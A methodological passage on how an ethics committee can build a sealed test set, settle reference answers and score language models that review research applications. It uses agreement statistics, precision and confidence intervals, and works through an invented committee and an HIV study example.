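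Eleven of the 14 models produced forbidden content for most of the conflicting requests. The other three did better mainly by declining. The share of conflicting requests that a model refused without producing forbidden content ranged from 0.7% to 66.3%, while the share it fulfilled acceptably ranged only from 9.7% to 22.6%. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so we also need to check how often each model refused the twins. No model refused more than 8 of them, which means the models that declined more conflicting requests were selective. Claude Sonnet 5, which came first, refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests and only 7 of their twins. The difference between its two refusal rates, a measure of selectivity, is (187 − 7) / 279, or about 65 percentage points. The median difference across the 14 models was 11 points.

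A committee can learn from two flaws in the twins. Nobody checked each twin against its clause, and the answers to 70 of the 279 were judged at least once to break the code, so some twins may not have been harmless. The conflicting request was also longer in 70% of pairs, so length might have revealed which request it was. Anichkov and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 91 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. The median difference fell only from 11 to 10 points, so length explains little of the result.

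The invented committee makes 60 pairs, each consisting of an original application and a copy with one added defect. It picks the originals from the 160 apparently sound applications in the sealed set, and two members reread each one for defects that the first reviewers missed. A third member then makes the copies, inserting a missing consent element in 20, a contradiction in 20, and an unaddressed risk in 20. Unaddressed risks are the hardest to create because the member has to remove the relevant safeguard from every document. If the protocol says that reminder texts will never mention HIV, for example, leaving that promise in any document would create a contradiction instead. So that signs of editing don't give away the defective copy to the model, the member also makes a harmless change of similar length in the original. A colleague who hasn't been told which version is which then tries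 to guess. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the wording needs more work.

Suppose one model reports the inserted problem in 57 of the 60 defective copies but also in 54 of the 60 sound originals, while another reports it in 45 copies and 6 originals. The first model has the higher sensitivity (95% against 75%), but it is mostly producing a standard list of concerns, since the defect raises its flagging rate by only 5 percentage points, compared with 65 for the second.

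The archive also contains some natural pairs. The HIV study's first submission and its approved version differ in the points the committee raised and in anything else the team tidied up. Staff can copy the first version and correct only the number of blood samples, so that the original and the copy differ in that defect alone and both still have the phone problem.

### Coverage

Suppose only 12 of the 220 applications in the sealed set involve adults who cannot consent for themselves, and three of these have a serious defect on record. A model could miss all three and still catch 57 of the 60 applications with serious defects, or 95%. The committee needs to count the cases for each group that matters to it, such as children, prisoners and pregnant women, and for each study type, such as interviews, surveys and drug trials. It can fill gaps with applications from earlier years or other committees,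 or by inserting defects into applications. If a group remains too small, the intended-use statement should exclude it.

Archives assembled for another purpose also have gaps. Gryaznov and colleagues left out observational studies, purely qualitative studies and trials in healthy volunteers. A later project on the same archive, *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, also excluded trials that never recruited anyone. That makes sense in a study of what happens to trials, but a committee reviews an application before anyone knows whether the trial will start.

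Gaps are much easier to see when somebody has recorded the features of each application in a database. *Quality assessment of applications for animal trials* describes such a database, built from 326 applications to the animal ethics committee of the Medical University of Vienna. It mainly covers the planning items in ARRIVE 2.0, a reporting guideline for animal research, and yields a quality score that the researchers compared across species and research areas. A tester could use the database to draw applications from every species and field, include both weak and strong ones, and get a provisional answer to whether each application covers a given item. The tester could not learn from the score what the committee objected to, or whether the expected benefit justified the harm to the animals.

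The Vienna applications contain 1,003 experiments, about three each, and anyone building a test from them should code each experiment separately. Vogt and colleagues counted a safeguard as present in a Swiss application if at least one of its experiments mentioned it. Under that rule, a model would lose a mark for correctly reporting that the safeguard was missing from the second of three experiments. Test builders should also check what the original committee was responsible for reviewing. Vienna's reviewers assess scientific merit and statistics, according to the Medical University of Vienna's *intramural committee for animal experimentation* page, so another committee that used Vienna's files might include objections outside its own remit.

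Other languages need their own test cases and readers. In the Swiss archive, applications in French described fewer safeguards than those in German. But one investigator had read all the French ones, and regional authorities may also have differed, so Vogt and colleagues could not tell whether language was the cause. At least two people should read the cases in each language. Software can also fail in a new language. When Anichkov and colleagues extended their pipeline to English, they found 12 faults in which a step defaulted to Russian without warning or lost track of the language. One check for banned words still used the Russian list, so it found nothing in the English text and reported a pass.

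To cover regions with different norms, the test needs applications from those regions, with reference answers from people who work there. Translating the archive would not be enough. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that the acceptable level of risk and the right way to seek consent can depend on local culture, education and income. Where a family shares one phone, the HIV study's daily message is a much greater threat to privacy, and in some places researchers would need a community leader's agreement before approaching anyone. *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare* includes a study in which Western-centred values influenced the clinical recommendations of Bard, Claude, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are old and the finding may not hold for current ones, which should be tested for the same problem.

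### Confidentiality and outside testers

A hosted model runs on a company's computers, so every test application leaves the institution, whereas a local model runs on the institution's own machines. Thorne and colleagues ran theirs on computers without outside access, and *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes a German hospital that kept cancer patients' documents and several models on its own servers. Local models also stay the same until somebody replaces them, so tests are easier to repeat. But results from a local model do not show how a hosted one will perform, so a committee that intends to use a hosted model has to send the test applications to that model.

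The committee can still choose how to send past applications to a model. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* built its test from hospital records using only the institution's own systems or approved platforms, and sent no clinical text through consumer services. Protections can differ by route even for models from the same company. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, disabled data collection on every API call, but ran three later models through a subscription that had no such setting, so its hidden test questions lost that protection. Before the first run, the committee should get the terms on storage, training and staff access in writing, and try the whole procedure on a fictional application.

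Publishing the sealed set would soon make it useless as a test, because models could memorize the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines whether models can write out public test questions that are absent from their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test together with their solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

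Outside testers don't need to receive the files. They can send their prompt and software to the committee, which runs them and returns only the total scores. Case-by-case results would let testers adjust their system to the sealed set. Total scores also allow this to some extent if testers can try 50 times, so the committee should limit the number of attempts. If testers must read the documents, they can do so on the premises under a confidentiality agreement. Thorne and colleagues showed each human assessor only single sections of a proposal, which protected the applicants but meant that nobody could judge whether the sections fitted together. An ethics committee that looks for contradictions between documents can't use this method.

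The committee can also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter changes. Anyone who later receives a file can use the code to confirm that it is the one used in the test. Anichkov and colleagues published fingerprints of the clauses they could not publish for copyright reasons. The committee should compute each fingerprint from a whole application, because an outsider could identify a very short text by computing the codes of likely guesses. Anichkov and colleagues also held back 220 pairs and did not reveal which ones. A committee can keep a similar reserve and refill it from each year's new applications.

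### The finished set

The test's documentation should state where the cases came from, why others were left out, which rules applied, who inserted each defect and who has seen the sealed set. It should also state the model's version and training cutoff, and how the committee sent the files to the model. The counts for the invented committee are as follows.

| Step | Serious defect on record | None on record | Total |
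|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received in the year | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Left after 24 refusals by applicants | 96 | 480 | 576 |
| Left after removing 16 repeat applications | 94 | 466 | 560 |
| Left after removing 20 scans and files in other languages | 92 | 448 | 540 |
| Sample: all files with a defect, half of the others | 92 | 224 | 316 |
| First version recovered | 80 | 210 | 290 |
| Development set (January to March) | 20 | 50 | 70 |
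| Sealed set (April to December) | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Sealed set with 60 altered copies added | 120 | 160 | 280 |

Whether 280 documents are enough depends on how precisely the committee wants to measure the error rates. The labels are also provisional. The reviewers missed a serious defect in 20 of the 500 applications that looked sound, or 4%, so about six of the 160 such applications in the sealed set probably have one. Somebody has to find these before the committee scores the model, because otherwise correct flags will count as errors.

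## Settling the right answer when reviewers disagree

The invented committee's sealed set has 220 real applications, and the only answers for them are the objections in the old decision letters. A different committee might have raised different objections. Several groups have measured how much committees differ by sending the same application to more than one.

### One application, many committees

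In its Shared Ethical Debate exercises, Britain's Health Research Authority sends around 20 committees a real application that already has a final decision, with the researchers' permission. Each committee discusses the application at a meeting and sends back its minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analysed two of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*.

In one exercise, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or more information, and six gave an unfavourable one. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some committees chose to reject the trial. They sorted the committees' comments into 130 themes, and only eight came up in more than half the committees. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep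 boxes" for babies who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one, and 14 of the 87 themes came up in at least half the committees.

Trace and Kolstoe then calculated what share of each committee's themes were these widely shared ones. The average was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial and 0.35 for the sleep boxes. So even in the sleep box exercise, about two-thirds of the themes in a typical committee's minutes were ones that most other committees did not raise.

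These figures probably overstate the disagreement about defects, because Trace and Kolstoe counted any mention of a theme, even a favourable one. The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise, and they could not question the researchers, as they normally would before rejecting a study.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, avoided the last two problems. They sent the same application to 12 British committees, whose members did not know that others had it, and answered every committee's queries with the same standardised information. The proposed trial would compare stopping and continuing milk feeds while premature babies receive blood transfusions, and would include babies unless their parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved it, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out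 consent invalid. Only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part, so these 12 may not be typical.

Testers tend to choose a contentious study for such exercises. Angell, Sutton and colleagues used a broader sample in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, in which three committees in the English Midlands each reviewed the same 18 applications in 2004 and 2005. All three reached the same decision on 11. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) reports that the three decision letters on each study also differed in the problems they raised and the remedies they recommended.

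Agreement has been worse among animal research committees. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, collected 150 protocols from 50 American committees and sent each to a second committee. The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. The second committee tended to be harsher, but this did not fully explain the lack of agreement, according to the summary *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*.

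### What is wrong with using the old decision

The cheapest answer key is the list of objections that the committee made at the time. This can mislead in three ways.

The committee may have missed a defect. Speich, Odutayo and colleagues (2022), in *A longitudinal assessment of trial protocols approved by research ethics committees*, checked 211 trial protocols approved by British committees against SPIRIT, the guideline on what protocols should contain. The typical protocol from 2016 adequately covered 72.5% of the guideline's items, and only 29 of that year's 108 protocols described audits or outside monitoring. The lack of a monitoring plan may well be a real defect. Many of the other gaps are harmless, such as missing authors' names, and SPIRIT is a guide for writing protocols, not a list of grounds for refusing approval.

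An objection may also reflect a committee's own preference. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the less common themes concerned the participant information sheet, and only four of those came up in more than a third of the committees. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that many reflect the preferences of one committee or even one member.

Finally, the rule behind an objection may have changed. In August 2025 the Health Research Authority's *HRA Latest* (2025) invited people to advise on simplified consent arrangements for trials, ahead of new regulations due in April 2026. A demand for a fuller consent process in a 2024 letter may be out of date for some trials.

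A model graded against the committee's past decisions scores higher if it copies all of this. Suppose a former chair of the invented committee insisted that information sheets fit on two pages. Suppose also that excess length is the only recorded defect in six of the 60 defective applications in the sealed set. A model with access to the committee's past decisions, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, could learn to flag length and catch all six. A model that ignores length would lose ten percentage points of sensitivity, although its review protects participants just as well.

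Past decisions also can't show that a model is better than the reviewers who made them. The invented committee requires a model to catch 110 defective applications a year, but an answer key made from its reviewers' decisions contains only the 100 they caught. Any others the model catches count as false alarms, so even a perfect model would be credited with only 100 and fail.

### Other ways to produce a reference answer

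In a fresh blinded review, reviewers who have not handled the application read the version first submitted, without seeing the original decision or any model's output. They may still share blind spots with the original reviewers, especially if they come from the same committee.

An expert panel can find more problems. Each expert first writes down their findings alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway them. The experts then discuss only the points where they differ, and an adjudicator who has not reviewed the application settles any remaining disagreements and records the reasons. The panel's membership matters as much as its procedure. Three statisticians might all overlook the message shown on a locked phone in the HIV study, while someone who takes HIV tablets would probably think of it immediately.

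For some defects, the tester can tie the answer to a quoted rule and a passage in the application, which makes people much more consistent. Speich and colleagues split the SPIRIT guideline into 64 specific components and practised applying them together. When a second person checked a sample of the protocols, the typical protocol needed changes to only 6% of the items.

*The goodness of ethics in research ethics review* points out that rules, being general, can still give the wrong answer for a particular research proposal. For example, participants normally sign a consent form, but in a study of people who keep their HIV status secret, that signature may be the only record linking them to the research. American regulations allow an exception for this, but a checklist with only the general rule would mark the missing signature as a defect. Each quoted rule therefore needs its exceptions listed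 beside it.

The table compares the time each method takes for the 220 applications. It assumes that a full reading takes two hours, copying out an old decision takes ten minutes, and checking an application against a list of rules takes half an hour. Each panel has three experts, who also spend half an hour in discussion.

| Reference answer | People's time | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
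| Original decision | 37 hours | A first list of possible defects | Copies the committee's omissions and habits |
| Fresh review by two blinded readers | 880 hours | Finding defects that the committee missed | The readers may disagree, with nobody to decide |
| Expert panel with adjudication | 1,650 hours | Risks that the documents do not mention | Expensive, and depends on who the experts are |
| Quoted rule and passage | 110 hours, plus writing the list | Missing consent elements and contradictions | Covers only what somebody has put on the list |

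The invented committee combines these methods. One new reader spends 440 hours going through all 220 applications blind, quoting a rule or passage wherever possible. Suppose this reader disagrees with the old decision on a fifth of the applications. Three experts then each spend an hour on each of those 44, which adds 132 hours. A full panel spends another 150 hours reading a random 20 of the other 176, looking for defects that both the original reviewers and the new reader missed. The total is 722 hours, less than half the time a full panel would need to read everything. That is still a lot to ask of unpaid volunteers, so committees with similar work would benefit from sharing a test.

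The 60 altered copies need less work because the tester knows which defect they added to each. Any problem in the original will also be in its copy, so the panel's decisions about the original apply to the copy too.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two members of the invented committee read the same 100 applications, and each sees a serious defect in 20. They agree on 80 of the 100, but they both see a serious defect in only 10.

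| | Second reviewer sees a defect | Second reviewer sees none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer sees a defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer sees none | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

When one reviewer finds a defect in an application, the other finds one only half the time. Most of their agreement comes from applications in which neither finds a defect.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If each reviewer picked 20 applications at random, both would pick the same application 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass over it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%. The formula is

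κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

A model that never flags anything would also agree with either reviewer on 80% of the applications, since each reviewer finds no defect in 80% of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 80%, so the model's kappa is 0. A vendor's claim of "80% agreement with expert reviewers" could therefore be true of a model that never flags a defect.

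Angell and colleagues compared committees' decisions on 18 applications in the English Midlands. If we count the single favourable decision as provisional, as they did, pairs of committees agreed 76% of the time. Most decisions were provisional, so chance alone would produce about 66% agreement. They report a kappa of 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. With so few applications, the true agreement could be anything from no better than chance to quite strong.

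They describe 0.286 as "slight" agreement, but it would be "fair" by the thresholds in Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*. These labels are only conventions, and a committee should always publish the counts behind them.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two people check 100 consent forms for a contact number. Both find it in 94 forms, and each misses it in three where the other finds it. They agree on 94% of the forms, yet kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce just over 94% agreement. Bilgin and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead to avoid this problem. For yes-or-no answers, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of "yes" answers from the two raters. The consent-form checkers would score 0.94 on AC1.

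However, AC1 can be badly misleading when the task is finding defects. The two reviewers in the table would score 0.71 against each other, while a useless model that never flags anything would score 0.76 against either of them. Alongside any such coefficient, the committee should report the proportion of one reviewer's flags that the other also raised, which is half for the two reviewers and zero for the model.

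High agreement on rule-based items also needs correcting for chance. Vogt and colleagues found that their two investigators agreed 91% to 97% of the time on the seven safeguards against bias. But only 2% to 18% of the Swiss applications mentioned each safeguard, so two people ticking boxes at random at those rates would agree about 82% of the time. The corresponding kappa is very roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which is still better agreement than most of the evidence shows for whole decisions.

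### Can a model score higher than people agree?

A model can be more than 80% accurate even if two reviewers agree only 80% of the time. Suppose 20 of the 100 applications really are defective, and the two reviewers make unrelated errors. The counts in the table are then consistent with each reviewer catching about 14 of the 20 defective applications and wrongly flagging about 6 of the 80 sound ones. Each reviewer would be right about 88 of the 100 applications, even though the two agree on only 80.

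A perfect model would match either reviewer on about 88 applications, with a kappa of roughly 0.6. The other 12 would count as the model's errors, although the reviewer made them. A model that imitated the reviewer exactly would score 100% while missing six defective applications. Disagreement between reviewers therefore limits how well a test based on one person's answers can measure a model, but not how good the model can be. A more careful answer key raises the score a perfect model can reach.

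Close agreement also does not prove that the reviewers are right. If nobody on the committee considers what appears on a locked phone, two members can agree perfectly about the HIV study and both be wrong. Repeated runs of a model can likewise agree and all be wrong.

A model's score also depends on whose answers are used as the key. Bilgin and colleagues compared how ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, five reviewers of varying seniority and the original authors judged whether 17 rheumatology articles reported the items in a standard checklist. Everyone agreed on simple items, such as whether an article stated its objectives. Both models agreed to a fair extent with the authors and junior reviewers on how the articles dealt with participants who dropped out, but Gemini's agreement with the senior reviewer was worse than chance (an AC1 of −0.25). On sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result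 depends on the researchers' assumptions, the models agreed more with the senior reviewer than with the authors.

Bilgin and colleagues suspect that the senior reviewer used tables and flowcharts to work out what happened to the dropouts, while the models looked for an explicit statement. This is plausible, but no one in their study examined the disputed items to decide who was right. An ethics committee needs someone to do this before it can call a disagreement an error.

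### When only the model found the problem

Some of the model's findings will match nothing in the answer key. Each could be a false alarm or a real problem that the reviewers missed. Counting them all as false alarms would understate the model's performance if any were real, but accepting every one that sounds convincing would be worse, because language models write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong.

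Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) compared human and model reviews without an answer key in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*. Two ethicists and two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, independently reviewed a proposal to collect online data about children who promote beauty products. Hey and colleagues concluded that models can already offer researchers valuable support, but this conclusion rests on a single proposal and their own judgement of the reviews.

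A committee can make that judgement harder to sway by having a staff member rewrite each unmatched finding, whether from a person or a model, as one plain sentence. The staff member leaves out the surrounding argument and adds a reference to the relevant passage. For the HIV study, the sentence might be "The daily message could appear on a locked phone, and the protocol does not prevent this." Bilgin and colleagues had a related concern, and made their models fill in a table without explanations so that the models could not invent them.

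Two assessors then judge the findings without knowing where each came from. They read the passage, write down which rule the study breaks or how a participant could be harmed, and only then decide whether the committee would require a change. If they can name neither a rule nor a harm, the finding is a false alarm. If they disagree, a third person decides or puts the finding in an "arguable" group that counts neither for nor against the model.

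The staff member mixes in decoys, which are plausible findings known to be wrong, to measure how often the assessors accept false findings. Suppose the assessors accept 5 of 20 decoys and 16 of the model's 40 unmatched findings. If they accept every real problem and a quarter of the false ones, only about eight of the 40 are real, since eight plus a quarter of the other 32 makes 16. With an error rate that high, the assessors should recheck all the passages before the committee uses their judgements.

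Any finding that survives re-examination goes into the answer key. The committee then re-marks the original reviewers and any other model in the test, taking credit away from those that missed it. The assessors should also re-examine a sample of the defects that the model overlooked, in case some were never real, and a sample of the findings that already matched the key. If they re-examine only the model's apparent false alarms, its score can rise but not fall. The committee has to write these rules before the run and report the score under both the old and new keys.

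### The objection that ethics has no right answers

Some people will object to this kind of testing because they think ethical judgement has no correct answer for a model to match. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019) makes a careful case for part of this view. A committee that follows a fixed procedure will decide consistently but must ignore many morally relevant factors. Discretion lets it consider those factors but makes its decisions inconsistent. The article compares ethics review with criminal sentencing and favours discretion, with some safeguards. If that is right, part of the variation between committees is not error, and a test that treats one committee's opinion as the truth will mark a model down for reasonable disagreement.

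But many of the questions a reviewer faces have right answers, whatever theory of ethics the reviewer holds. For example, the HIV study's information sheet leaves out two blood samples.

When committees disagree, the dispute may be about fact or law. In the herbal medicine exercise, committees interpreted the word "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently. McWhirter and Eckstein, in *Data Sharing for Secondary Research in Australia*, collected 18 committee deliberations on a request to reuse data from a trial in very premature babies. One committee thought the Privacy Act did not apply because the data was de-identified. Another saw a clear risk that somebody could recognise the families, since so few babies are born that early. A privacy lawyer and a statistician could probably settle most of this. The committees also split over whether the researchers needed new consent, perhaps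 partly because they had received two versions of the original consent terms.

Opt-out consent in the feeding trial is a harder case because the committees reached opposite conclusions after seeing the same documents and the same defence of the design. The reference answer should therefore set out what a competent review has to cover and which conclusions are defensible. To pass, a model's review would have to state that babies take part by default, discuss whether parents would really understand this, and take into account that both feeding practices are already common. It could then either accept or reject the consent process. A review would fail if it left out the opt-out, or if it rejected the trial on the grounds that stopping feeds is an untested treatment.

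To draw up the range, the committee can ask people from several committees to answer separately and give their reasons. A conclusion belongs in the range if its reasons fit the facts and the law, however few people reach it. In its new debates, the Health Research Authority similarly asks individual members, rather than whole committees, about current dilemmas and tries to build a consensus, according to its *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* for 2023–24. The first debate, on paying young people and their families to take part in research, drew 207 members, compared with about 140 in the older exercises. Such a debate could supply the arguments for a range and show roughly how many members support each position.

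Sometimes the range of reviewers' answers will be so wide that no answer falls outside it. The committee then cannot test the model on that task and should exclude the task from the model's intended use.

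## Scoring the findings and choosing the size of the test

The invented committee's readers have now written an answer key for its sealed set. They removed six recorded defects that reflected only the former chair's dislike of long information sheets and added six that the original reviewers had missed, so the set still has 60 defective applications, 160 sound ones and 60 altered copies. The model writes its comments in ordinary prose, so someone has to decide which ones match the key before anyone can calculate a score.

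### Matching a finding to the answer key

A finding should count as a match only if it identifies the same problem as the answer key, in the same place and for the right reason. The key for the HIV study lists two defects: the two missing blood samples and the message on the locked phone. The table applies this rule to four possible findings.

| Model's finding | Match? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The information sheet lists two blood samples, but the protocol schedules four. | Yes | Problem, place and reason all agree with the key. |
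| The information sheet should describe the procedures more clearly. | No | Right document, but no specific problem. |
| The recruitment poster gives the wrong number of blood samples. | No | Wrong place: the poster doesn't mention blood samples. |
| The daily message threatens privacy because the phone company could store it. | No | Right place, wrong reason. |

If the researchers acted on the last finding and changed phone company, a partner could still read the message.

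Scores can be much lower when a model must identify the problem as well as its location. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Together, three AI reviewers commented on the part of the paper addressed by 83.0% of the human reviewers' points, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. In *FLAWS*, models return suspect passages, so a model can score by quoting the right sentence without explaining what is wrong with it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) first checks that the quoted passage contains the planted error, then has a model judge whether the explanation identifies it.

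Missing information needs a different rule because there is no passage to quote. Omissions also seem to be particularly hard to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions. For a missing consent element, the invented committee accepts a finding if the model names the document and the missing element. For a contradiction, the model must cite both passages. For an unaddressed risk, it must cite the passage that creates the risk and say how it could harm a participant.

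Markers also need to split comments that describe several problems and count repeated findings once. The committee tries out these rules on its development set and finalizes them before opening the sealed set.

### Long lists of concerns

In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and raised 512 findings, about 51 per paper. The weakest caught 30 errors and raised 125 findings. Systems that raised more findings usually caught more errors, although one version of GPT-5.5 raised 704 and caught only 66. Litvak did not measure how many of the findings were wrong, so the results do not establish which system would be most useful to a reviewer.

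Suppose a model attaches the same 40 concerns to every application, such as "privacy safeguards may be inadequate" and "participants may feel pressured to take part". A lenient marker would credit it with finding many of the defects. But it would produce 24,000 findings a year for the invented committee, and checking them at five minutes each would take 2,000 hours.

Strict matching removes much of this advantage, and a limit on the number of findings removes most of the rest. The committee's workload mark is 20 minutes per flagged application, enough to check four findings, so the committee tells the model to rank its findings by importance and scores only the first four. An application counts as caught if at least one of those four matches a serious defect. The committee separately reports the share of all serious defects found, since some applications have several.

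The number of passages counted strongly affects the score. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 found the planted error in 19.2% of papers when only its first three passages counted and in 39.1% when its first ten did. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the same number of passages counts for both. *FLAWS* also limited the length of each passage, because a model could otherwise highlight the whole paper.

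False alarms also need a penalty. A sound application counts as wrongly flagged if the model raises any finding that the committee would not require the researchers to act on. This includes trivial points as well as mistakes, since both take up the reviewer's time. When Nguyen and colleagues offered a review tool to the public, users voted against 283 comments. A model sorted these by likely reason and labelled 109 as false positives, 49 as trivial and 43 as unreasonable requests for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures describe what annoyed people and can't be used to estimate how often the tool was wrong.

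Some tests count every finding outside the answer key as a false alarm, including the one in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025). This is reasonable only if the key is nearly complete, so the invented committee re-examines unmatched findings before counting any as false alarms.

The committee can score catches and false alarms on one scale with the time values it used to set its pass marks. Each extra defective application caught adds eight hours, and each flag subtracts 20 minutes. A model that catches 12 extra applications with 240 flags scores 96 − 80 = 16 hours. One that catches 10 with 150 flags scores 80 − 50 = 30 hours, so it is the better choice even though it catches fewer.

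### Severity and invented citations

The committee should report results for serious and minor defects separately, because a combined score can hide missed serious defects even when they earn more points. Suppose a serious defect earns five points and a minor one earns one, and the key contains 10 serious and 50 minor defects. A model that finds all the serious defects and none of the minor ones scores 50. A model that finds 2 serious defects and 40 minor ones also scores 50, although it misses eight problems that could harm participants.

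People also agree less about severity than about correctness. Kim and colleagues had experts judge whether each criticism was correct and how significant it was. When two experts judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance, rated on three levels, only 59.9% of the time. If a single score combined correctness and severity, the disagreement about severity would affect every result.

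Invented citations need their own score because a model may find a real problem but support it with a regulation that does not exist, and sensitivity does not measure this. A person checks whether each regulation, guideline or past decision the model cites exists and supports the model's claim. Software can check quotations from the application by searching for the exact words.

Automatic checks of outside references are less dependable. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that found 67 of 68 broken citations and cross-references planted in papers. It raised 1,755 findings on 27 real papers, and 1,334 of them concerned whether a reference exists. Most of these came from PDF files whose references lacked a standard identifier, so the program had to search by title. A person therefore has to look for a reference before the committee calls it invented.

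### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Once the markers have finished, every application falls into one of four groups. A defective application is either caught (a true positive, *TP*) or missed (a false negative, *FN*), and a sound one is either flagged (a false positive, *FP*) or left alone (a true negative, *TN*). The three main scores are

Sensitivity = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Specificity = *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*)

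Precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

The committee calculates specificity per application because nobody can count the problems that a model rightly did not raise. It can also calculate precision across individual findings, which shows when a model names the real defect alongside three false ones.

Precision depends on how common defects are. The table shows the results for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, first on a test set in which half the items are defective and then in a normal year for the committee.

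| | Test set: 300 defective, 300 sound | Normal year: 120 defective, 480 sound |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 270 | 108 |
| False flags | 30 | 48 |
| Misses | 30 | 12 |
| Precision | 90% | 69% |

The model is equally accurate in both columns, but in a normal year it sees four sound applications for every defective one, so it has more chances to raise a false alarm. Nearly a third of its flags are wrong. For any share of defective applications *P*,

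Precision = (sensitivity × *P*) / (sensitivity × *P* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *P*))

Doctors use this formula for diagnostic tests, as in *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy*. If only one application in 20 were defective, the same model's precision would be 32%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless you also know the share of defective cases in the vendor's test.

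Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from one setting to another if the cases are similar. They would not carry over from a test full of defects that are easy to spot to a committee that mostly sees subtle ones.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor summary, because a model that never flags anything would again score about 80%. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, asked 16 models whether 150 published trials met each of 37 reporting requirements. One model was right 80.6% of the time, but always answering "compliant" would have scored 69.7%. On the items that authors had failed to report properly, no model scored above 0.385 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision. Those models are now old, but any accuracy figure for a newer model can conceal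 the same problem.

The committee also has to decide how to treat cases without a usable answer. *AusClinBench* reports separately how often a model declines to answer, because a person can take over those questions, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no warning. It leaves out calls that return nothing, but a committee should count a blank result on a defective application as a miss, because in real use nobody would be warned of the defect.

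### How much a small test can show

Suppose the model catches 54 of the 60 real defective applications, or 90%. With 60 different applications, it might have caught 50 or 57. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty: if the committee repeated the test many times on new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true sensitivity. The simplest formula is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

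where *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases. This gives 82% to 98%. However, for a model that catches all 60 it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the committee could be certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 54 of 60 it runs from 80% to 95%, and for 60 of 60 from 94% to 100%.

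*AusClinBench* passes a model if its whole Wilson interval lies above the threshold and fails it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval crosses the threshold, the test needs more questions. The rule is sensible but demanding in a small test. The invented committee's threshold for sensitivity is about 92%, so a model tested on 60 problems would need a perfect score to pass, because catching 59 gives an interval that starts at 91%.

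The committee's own rule is to compare the score itself with the mark, so in a test with 60 defective applications, a model must catch at least 55 to pass. A model that catches 85% of defects in the long run would pass about 10% of the time, compared with 2% in a test with 120 defective applications. A model that catches 95% would fail the 60-application test about 8% of the time. The committee should work out these error rates before the run and decide whether it can accept them.

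The rule of three estimates how high the error rate could still be when a test finds no errors. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. If staff check 150 of the model's citations and find none invented, up to 2% could still be invented, so a model that produces 500 citations a year might invent ten of them. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 citations without an error.

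### Choosing the number of applications

To find the number of cases it needs, the committee turns the simple interval formula around:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

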